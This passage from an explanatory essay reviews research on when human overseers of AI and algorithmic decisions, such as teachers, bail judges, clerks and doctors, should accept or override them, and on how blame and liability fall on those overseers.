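A larger part of the problem had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still 1.38 points away from the fair one, even though the list of right answers made the fair grade easy to work out. One likely reason is *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. An auditor who saw only the AI results might attribute the whole 1.58-point gap to trust in AI, even though a colleague's harsh grade had almost as much influence.

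For lenient grades, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels, but that estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of all the teachers together provides better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

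Megalokonomou suggests, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), that teachers defer to the AI only when it is strict because people interpret strictness as competence. The study's evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability after entering their own grade, so they may have chosen ratings that fitted what they had just done. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, though the difference was smaller than for lenient grades. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that 73% of the effect arose because the AI seemed more competent. The researchers also attribute 47% to teachers' belief that the grader took responsibility for its decisions. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two explanations must overlap.

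The teachers didn't express much faith in AI in general, either. They rated their willingness to let AI grade at about -1 on average, on a scale from -5 to +5. As in Skitka's flight experiment, people deferred to the system without thinking especially highly of it.

The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Still, a bank has no reason to assume that its most technically confident clerks will be best at catching the system's mistakes.

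A freeze is like a harsh grade in that the person it affects would want it reversed. If the result carries over, a clerk would be more willing to leave an innocent customer's account frozen when the AI proposed the freeze than when a colleague did. This is only a guess, because unfreezing an account could let a thief empty it, and a teacher who changes a grade takes no such risk.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

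If people accept wrong choices because they trust the system too much, a warning should make them more careful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants saw pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and judged whether the patient had an imaginary disease, depending on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled each picture positive or negative. It was right in 50 of 60 cases, but always wrong about one type of picture, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

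The task needed no expertise, and participants had to pass a practice round first. Following the AI took no more clicks than contradicting it, but it let participants avoid looking closely at the cells.

In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the rate of success, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The clearest result is that the students who read about a 20% error rate did better than those who read nothing, and even that difference was significant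 only in the second half of the assisted task.

The next two experiments replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The second experiment had 198 participants. The third had 243, including a group that read the warning but never received any advice from the AI. These were the average error rates on the pictures that the AI got wrong:

| | AI, no warning | AI with warning | Warning, no AI |
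|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with the AI's advice | 30% | 17% | No such group |
| Third experiment, with the AI's advice | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| Third experiment, after the AI was off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

The warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. People found these pictures easy when they judged for themselves, getting only 4% wrong. When the AI's wrong label appeared above the picture, they got about a third wrong, whether or not they had read the warning.

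Some of the influence lasted after the researchers switched the AI off. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped at this stage, because people who had read it no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, while unwarned people still did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the direct difference between the warned and unwarned groups that had used the AI (15% against 24%) was not significant either.

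In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who had used the AI also said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. A warning that the AI made mistakes could therefore have added little to what they knew. A clerk who knows that the fraud system is wrong one time in six still needs a way to identify which decisions are wrong.

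Vicente and Matute also expected people to resist the AI more when it missed sick patients than when it wrongly diagnosed healthy ones, because missing a disease seems worse. Participants tended to follow the AI more when it wrongly diagnosed healthy patients, but the difference was not significant in either experiment. The disease was imaginary, and participants had no medical training and nothing at stake, so they may not have cared which mistake they made. The result therefore doesn't contradict the teacher experiment, where the participants were professionals who knew what a bad grade means to a student.

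### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Another line of research suggests that people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. Participants could also use a statistical model that made better predictions than they did. In the first of five studies, the researchers assigned 361 participants to four groups. Beforehand, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the students' actual results, one made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, one did both, and one did neither.

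Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction that came close. People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, and attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver will shrug off their own bad detour but may stop trusting a satnav that suggests one.

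Algorithm aversion would lead an overseer to make wrongful overrides, and could explain why a clerk stops more freezes after the system has wrongly locked out a pensioner. Zeelenberg and colleagues' work on regret suggests a different reason, that people find it harder to justify carrying on as before after any bad outcome. If a colleague had locked the pensioner out instead, algorithm aversion would give us reason to expect a smaller reaction from the clerk, but the regret explanation would not.

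Several differences between the experiments help to explain why people abandon a good model after seeing it err, yet keep following an AI that they know is wrong a sixth of the time.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice for all ten students before seeing any of the model's new predictions. An overseer instead decides each case with the system's answer already on the screen. Someone can dislike a system in general, as many of the Greek teachers did, and still find a particular answer persuasive.

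Participants in the prediction studies also saw the true result each time, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. Overseers rarely get feedback this clear, and people have no reason to abandon a system if they don't see its mistakes. This may be why three wrong claims at the start made no difference to the people checking emissions figures.

The order of successes and failures might matter too. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten pictures so that participants wouldn't form a bad impression of it, which means their experiments took place in conditions that encourage people to rely on an AI. First impressions had no effect in the emissions experiment, however, which is a reason for caution about this explanation. The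 studies Beck and colleagues review also suggest that the difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI influence whether they trust a system too much or too little.

Having some control over the result also reduces the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report three further studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An overseer who can override a decision is in a similar position, so giving clerks that power could make them more comfortable with the fraud system as a whole, even when it is wrong.

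Professionals can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. The same shadow on a scan may mislead both the AI and the radiologist, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

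This can be true even though Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, the AI puts it at 80%, and the best estimate from all the evidence would be 60%. A radiologist who moves only to 40% has given the AI too little weight. But if the patient turns out to be healthy, the AI has still moved the radiologist's estimate further from the truth. A clerk could likewise ignore too many of the fraud system's good recommendations and still accept some of its bad ones. Telling that clerk to trust the system less might prevent a few wrongful acceptances, but it would add to the wrongful overrides.

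## How sure an overseer should be before overriding

How much doubt justifies overriding the fraud system depends on what each mistake costs and how often the system is wrong.

### The threshold

Suppose the system proposes to freeze an account and the clerk has a veto. Let *p* be the probability that the freeze is wrong, given everything the clerk has seen. Let *A* be the loss from a wrongful acceptance, which leaves an innocent customer unable to pay the rent, and *B* the loss from a wrongful override, which lets a thief empty the account. The average loss is *pA* from accepting and (1 − *p*)*B* from overriding, so overriding is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is one half if the two losses are equal.

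Two more terms bring this closer to how people behave. Let *e* be the effort of overriding, such as a phone call and a written reason. Let *k* be the extra weight that omission bias gives to harm caused by overriding, where *k* = 1 means no extra weight. The clerk now overrides only if

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*kB* + *e*

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*kB* + *e*) / (*A* + *kB*).

| *A* | *B* | *k* | *e* | Override if *p* is above |
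|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A clerk who thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer is innocent would override with *k* = 1 and accept with *k* = 2. With both losses at 10, the expected loss is 6 for accepting and 4 for overriding, so the bias adds 2. The bias changes the decision only when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.67, and it adds at most about 3.3 in that range. The last two rows of the table show that the losses can matter more than the bias.

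The bank might reasonably count *e*, since it pays for the clerk's time. It has less reason to count *k*, because a customer loses the same amount whether or not the clerk pressed a key.

Effort raises the threshold much more for a clerk who doesn't care much about customers. If both losses feel like 10 to the clerk, with *k* = 1, a phone call that takes 1 unit of effort raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55. If the clerk feels only a tenth of those losses but all of the effort, then *A*, *B* and *e* are all 1, so the threshold is 1 and the clerk won't override even when certain that the freeze is wrong.

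A recommendation can also change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't just learning more about the defendants. Albright's results are consistent with judges feeling less liable for a mistake that the algorithm had recommended, which would lower *A* in the formula. If *A* falls from 10 to 5 while *B* stays at 10, the threshold rises to 0.67, as it does when omission bias doubles the weight of *B*.

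When the AI needs approval before it acts, omission bias puts the extra weight on *A* instead. With *k* = 2 and no effort, the threshold falls to 10/30, or 0.33, and the same clerk would block freezes that are probably right.

### A thousand freezes

To estimate *p*, the clerk should start from how often the system is wrong. Suppose it proposes 1,000 freezes and 20 are mistaken. The clerk overrides 80% of the mistaken freezes and 5% of the correct ones.

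| | Clerk accepts | Clerk overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **980 correct freezes** | 931 | 49 |
| **20 mistaken freezes** | 4 | 16 |

The bank ends up with 53 errors, 4 that the clerk missed and 49 that the clerk introduced. Without the clerk, it would have had 20.

The clerk overrides on too little evidence. Only 16 of the 65 overridden freezes were wrong, so when the clerk was suspicious, *p* was about 25%, well below the 50% threshold for equal losses. The clerk was 16 times as likely to suspect a mistaken freeze as a correct one, but there were 49 times as many correct freezes.

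To break even while still catching 16 errors, the clerk could wrongly override no more than 16 of the 980 correct freezes, or about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that every wrongful override produces a wrong result and that both errors are equally harmful. The first assumption holds if the clerk's veto is final. But if an override only sends the account to a second reviewer, who reinstates correct freezes within ten minutes, the 49 wrongful overrides may cause little more than 49 short delays. If one error is more harmful than the other, the clerk's overrides are worthwhile when a wrongful acceptance does more than about three times (49/16) as much harm as a wrongful override.

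The value of the same clerk also depends on how good the system is:

| System's errors per 1,000 | Errors left after the clerk's review |
|---|---|
| 200 | 80 |
| 100 | 65 |
| 20 | 53 |

The clerk stops being useful when the system's error rate falls below about 6%. If a bank installs a better fraud system, its clerk could therefore go from helpful to harmful even though the clerk has not changed. The clerk would need to know that the system had improved and override it less often.

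### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory applies to the clerk as it does to an alerting system. *Sensitivity* is now the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and the evidence the clerk needs before objecting is called the *criterion*. Let *H* be the share of the system's errors that the clerk overrides, and *F* the share of its correct choices that the clerk overrides. The standard formulas are:

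- sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A clerk who is guessing has a *d′* of 0. A clerk with a higher *c* is more reluctant to object.

The clerk in the example has a *d′* of 2.49 and a *c* of 0.40. If the evidence follows the bell curves that the theory assumes, we can work out what would happen if the clerk kept the same sensitivity but became more reluctant to object:

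| Criterion | Mistaken freezes caught, of 20 | Correct freezes overridden, of 980 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16 | 49 | 53 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 1.57 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 | 15 |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A criterion of 1.57 leaves the fewest total errors this clerk can achieve. The clerk would then miss more than half of the system's mistakes, and a manager who counted only the errors caught would probably think the clerk had become lazy. Reducing the total much further would take greater sensitivity. To catch 80% of the mistakes and merely break even, the clerk would need a *d′* of about 3.0.

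Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight in this way. They call oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. The clerk with a criterion of 0.40 fails this test. They consider unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness may be harder to detect. If the system freezes the accounts of one ethnic group twice as often as it should, a single freeze can still look reasonable, and a clerk who reviews files one at a time may never see the pattern.

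Langer and colleagues also consider how the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and the readiness to object. Separating the two helps in choosing a remedy. Access to the customer's payslips, or time to read them, could improve sensitivity. Requiring a form for each override mostly affects the readiness to object, lowering it as the extra typing seems to have done in the emissions experiment. An instruction to "be more critical" would probably raise it.

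### How advice changes the criterion

Two ways of presenting AI help can lead to equally accurate decisions but different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in puzzles made of 16 words, which included misleading clues. A control group worked alone, while three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants in these three groups also saw explanations or could explore other interpretations. A fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation.

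Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. This group was the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a recommendation alone.

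The lower criterion, which Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias, isn't necessarily a fault. The control group was very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there. The experiment gives only weak grounds for preferring the hypothesis-driven design to a plain recommendation, because the criteria under the two designs differed by only 0.10 and the comparisons that Benk and Miller report are with the control group.

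*Accepting or Overriding an AI Decision* also concludes that experts are as susceptible to recommendations as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had greater sensitivity but no different criterion. However, all the participants were lay people, so "expert" means someone who was good at word puzzles. And even if knowledge doesn't predict the criterion, recommendations could still change it more for some people than for others.

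The result is also easy to misapply to overriding, because Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed to say that a theme was present, not that the AI was wrong. The closest equivalent at the bank is how much evidence a clerk needs to conclude that an account is stolen. A clerk who needed less evidence would accept more of the system's freezes, but would also freeze more accounts that the system had left open.

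A clerk should use a different criterion for each kind of advice. If the system is usually right, the clerk should need little evidence to conclude that a flagged account is stolen, and a lot to conclude that an unflagged one is. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion toward an aid's advice, but by less than they should. A clerk who shifts too little will override the system too often, even while following it most of the time.

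### Measuring whether real overrides help

Outside experiments, people often can't see what would have happened under the other decision. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant can't miss a court date or commit a crime while on release, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Judges also differ in how many people they want to release. A lenient judge who overrides a recommendation to detain may accept the algorithm's risk estimate but be willing to tolerate more risk.

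*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses both problems using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

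Angelova and colleagues separated judges' skill from their leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. The researchers ask what this misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. If it would have been 16%, the judge's discretion added two percentage points. This comparison is close to a test of sensitivity because it holds the criterion fixed.

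The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. If one judge releases almost everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those defendants is a good estimate of the rate for everyone below that score, including those whom stricter judges detained. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges.

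On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 journal version reports the same 90/10 split.

These figures depend on the extrapolation, though several versions of it gave similar results. They also depend on what counts as a good decision. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fair. If judges were also supposed to weigh other factors, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children, a higher misconduct rate wouldn't mean they had decided badly.

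Overrides also seem to have done more harm than good in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired counted as an exception. The researchers judged the results mainly by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms spent weeks training each one.

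The test was useful, since workers hired after it was introduced stayed about 25% longer. But a one standard deviation increase in the exceptions a manager made was associated with about 6% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which every green applicant turned the job down. They addressed this partly by looking at pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, and the pattern held there. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool who were passed over at first but started later. The passed-over workers stayed 12–14% longer. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions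 were not associated with noticeably higher output.

The study compares managers with each other, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made a few well-founded exceptions could still have done better than one who made none.

### What the overseer knows that the system does not

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that overrides can correct a system's errors. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20, and for the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. A technical fault then made the tool miscalculate some scores, often by reading parts of a family's record as zero.

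In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in that range whose displayed score had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

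The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They followed 66% of all the tool's flags for mandatory investigation and 57% of the mistaken ones, so they were somewhat more likely to override a flag when it was wrong.

The threshold formula may explain why. If a score looks too low, accepting it may leave a child in danger, while wrongly overriding it leads to an unnecessary visit. If the first loss is nine times the second, a worker should override whenever *p* is above 0.10. When a score looks too high, the losses are reversed and the threshold becomes 0.90, before counting the effort of asking a supervisor. The workers may therefore have noticed many of the inflated scores and reasonably investigated anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland, who tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but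 follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

An important limitation of the study is that it counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the tool should have displayed, so a correct score could still be a poor prediction of what happened to the child. The workers did take the tool into account, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases after it arrived, up from 58% of comparable cases before. This matters because a worker who ignored the tool and read the file carefully would also have seemed to catch its errors.

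These workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they heard about the call and could still open the correct records when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well.

A fact that the system lacks can change *p* far more than a second opinion about facts it already has. Suppose again that 2% of freezes are wrong. The clerk reviews the same payment history the system used and thinks it seems innocent. If that impression is five times as common with mistaken freezes as with correct ones, *p* rises from 2% to only 9%. Suppose instead that the clerk learns the "suspicious" payment went to the customer's landlord, which was information unavailable to the system. If that is 200 times as common with mistaken freezes as with correct ones, *p* rises to 80%. With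 equal losses, the clerk should accept the freeze in the first case and stop it in the second.

The bail judges had a little information that the algorithm didn't use. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. The report mentioned things such as homelessness and signs of mental illness. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so the difference seems to come from how they used this extra information.

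In a survey, the judges who outperformed the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The algorithm also lacked information about that arrest, but the arrest was almost irrelevant to the defendant whose case the judge was deciding.

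The hiring managers met applicants or read their résumés, so they had information that the test didn't capture. Hoffman and colleagues note that interviewers are often overconfident in their ability to read people. The managers were unlikely to supervise the workers they hired, so they would have found it harder to discover when their impressions were wrong. Private information therefore isn't enough to justify an override if the overseer can't tell whether it predicts anything.

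Sometimes the overseer knows something that the system's designers deliberately left out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had advice from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, some had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and others had no advice.

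Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI about equally often, and they followed neither very closely. Without AI advice, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI's advice removed their preference for women but not for Germans, while the generic AI's advice led them to favour men. Human oversight therefore did not stop the generic AI's discrimination and partly undid the fair AI's neutrality.

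Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred. This is true in that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but the influence was no stronger with an AI than without one, so people seem to have brought their usual biases to the task. The experiment also gave them little chance to add anything useful. They saw the same characteristics that the generic AI used, and the fair AI used all of these except gender and nationality, which it left out to avoid discrimination. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

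Medical studies also suggest that context matters. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication, perhaps because they know more. In research on radiologists, AI predictions did not improve decisions on average, except when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

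Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of the judges beat the algorithm, but they usually couldn't say reliably which judges did, even though each had handled at least 100 cases. This makes it hard to give discretion only to overseers who use it well. The better judges resembled the others in experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

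Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding when to override either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The election seems to have made the judges less willing to override those recommendations.

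## Blame and responsibility for accepting or overriding

An elected judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may have to explain that decision to voters. Most overseers answer to someone, even if only a manager. If the people they answer to blame them more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly accepting its decision, overseers who want to avoid blame have a reason to accept the decision, whether or not it is right.

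### A standby driver who swerves and one who does nothing

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018 preprint; journal version 2020) studied blame for crashes in cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the standby driver watches and can override. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In the first of three studies, 786 Americans read about two crashes on a mountain road.

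A *bad intervention* is a wrongful override. A man is walking in the other lane and the main driver rightly stays in lane, but the standby driver overrides, swerves and kills the man. A *missed intervention* is a wrongful acceptance. The man is walking in the car's own lane and the brakes fail. The main driver wrongly stays in lane, and the standby driver, who could have swerved into the empty lane, does nothing.

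Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale. Their answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them. These are the averages for the standby driver:

| Standby driver | Bad intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Human, overseeing a machine | 86.9 | 72.7 |
| Human, overseeing a human | 84.2 | 74.0 |
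| Machine, overseeing a human | 83.9 | 53.5 |
| Machine, overseeing a machine | 81.1 | 68.5 |

A human who oversaw a machine received about 14 points more blame for swerving into the man than for failing to save him. Awad and colleagues didn't test this difference, but the confidence intervals are far apart, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Omission bias could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two stories. In the missed-intervention story, the main driver also makes a mistake and can take some of the blame. That story is also the only one in which the brakes fail, so participants could partly blame the car's maintenance or bad luck.

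The second study, with 779 participants, helps with the first of these problems because some participants read about an ordinary car with a single human driver. They gave the driver 85 for swerving into the man and 76 for failing to avoid him, a gap of 9 points. The gap for a human overseeing a machine was 13 in the same study. Having someone else to blame may therefore account for about four points, and omission bias and the brakes together for the other nine.

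The third study, with 973 participants, removes the difference in the brakes by having them fail in both stories. The standby driver either swerves away from one pedestrian and kills five, or does nothing while the car kills five, when swerving would have killed one. A human overseeing a machine received an average rating of 38 for swerving and 42 for doing nothing. The preprint doesn't include a test of this comparison either, and the dilemma is an imperfect check because someone dies whatever the driver does. Both averages were far below the standby driver's ratings in the other studies. Still, omission bias should have made swerving look worse than doing nothing. Because it didn't, the failed brakes may explain much of the gap in the first two studies.

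A rating of 73 is still a lot of blame, so an overseer who lets a fatal mistake stand would probably not escape criticism.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

A standby driver can override the car by turning the wheel or accept its decision by doing nothing. But a doctor advised by an AI has to prescribe something either way, so a dislike of action can't explain any difference in blame between accepting and rejecting the advice.

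In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug, and the system suggests either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, 693 were excluded for failing comprehension checks, though including them gave similar results.

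Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

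| Average reasonableness, from 1 to 7 | AI advises standard dose: doctor accepts | AI advises standard dose: doctor rejects | AI advises high dose: doctor accepts | AI advises high dose: doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

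(For the German doctors who judged acceptance of the high dose, Tacconelli and colleagues' text gives an average of 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The figure 6.07 fits their other results.)

All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice in this story also gives a very unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In the original study, the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the AI had advised against it. The high dose scored 5.09 and 3.87, respectively. Either dose therefore scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it.

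Giving the standard dose also improved the doctor's rating by 0.68 points, whether the doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Participants seem to have judged the doctor more favourably for following the AI and, separately, for giving the customary treatment, with following the AI counting for nearly twice as much.

The American replication found the same pattern with smaller effects. The AI's backing made a difference of 0.42 points for either dose, and choosing the standard dose made a difference of 0.29. In Germany, the effect of the AI's backing varied more, from 0.07 points among laypeople judging the high dose to 0.76 among doctors judging the same dose. Tacconelli and colleagues present the American result as evidence that the pattern is stable over time. Its direction was stable, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two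 studies used different recruitment companies, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Americans have changed their minds about medical AI.

Neither study supports the view that a doctor is legally safer rejecting an AI's unusual recommendation and giving the standard dose. That view follows from some legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following personalised AI advice. In the original study, participants rated accepting the high dose as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it. In the replication, Tacconelli and colleagues found accepting and rejecting "statistically equivalent" in all three groups.

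However, "equivalent" here means only that the difference was probably smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points on this scale. The American gap for standard advice, which Tacconelli and colleagues treat as a real effect, was only 0.71 points. Accepting or rejecting unusual advice could therefore still have a modest advantage.

The ratings also differ from verdicts. Even the lowest-rated decision in the replication averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Participants decided alone, without the rival expert witnesses a real jury would hear, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But those settlements depend partly on what the lawyers expect a jury to do, so jurors' opinions can matter to a doctor who never goes to trial.

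### When the AI turns out to have been right

The comparison between doctors who accepted advice and those who rejected it has a more serious problem. In every story, the doctor's chosen treatment harmed the patient. Participants were therefore comparing a doctor who made the same mistake as a sophisticated system with one who, as Tobia and colleagues point out, overruled a system that was right.

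A bank's records would contain the same imbalance. The fraud system was right whenever a clerk's override let a thief empty an account, and wrong whenever the clerk's acceptance locked out an innocent customer. If a manager reviews only the cases that went badly, every override they see will therefore be a mistake by the clerk.

If a study offers only two doses, one of them correct, a doctor who harms the patient by rejecting the AI's dose must have rejected the correct one. Researchers could avoid this by adding a third dose, so that the doctor could reject the AI's harmful dose and choose another that is equally harmful. If participants still judged that doctor more harshly than one who accepted the AI's dose, they would be penalising the rejection itself.

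Until someone runs that experiment, the most useful evidence comes from mock-jury studies that include a doctor working without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

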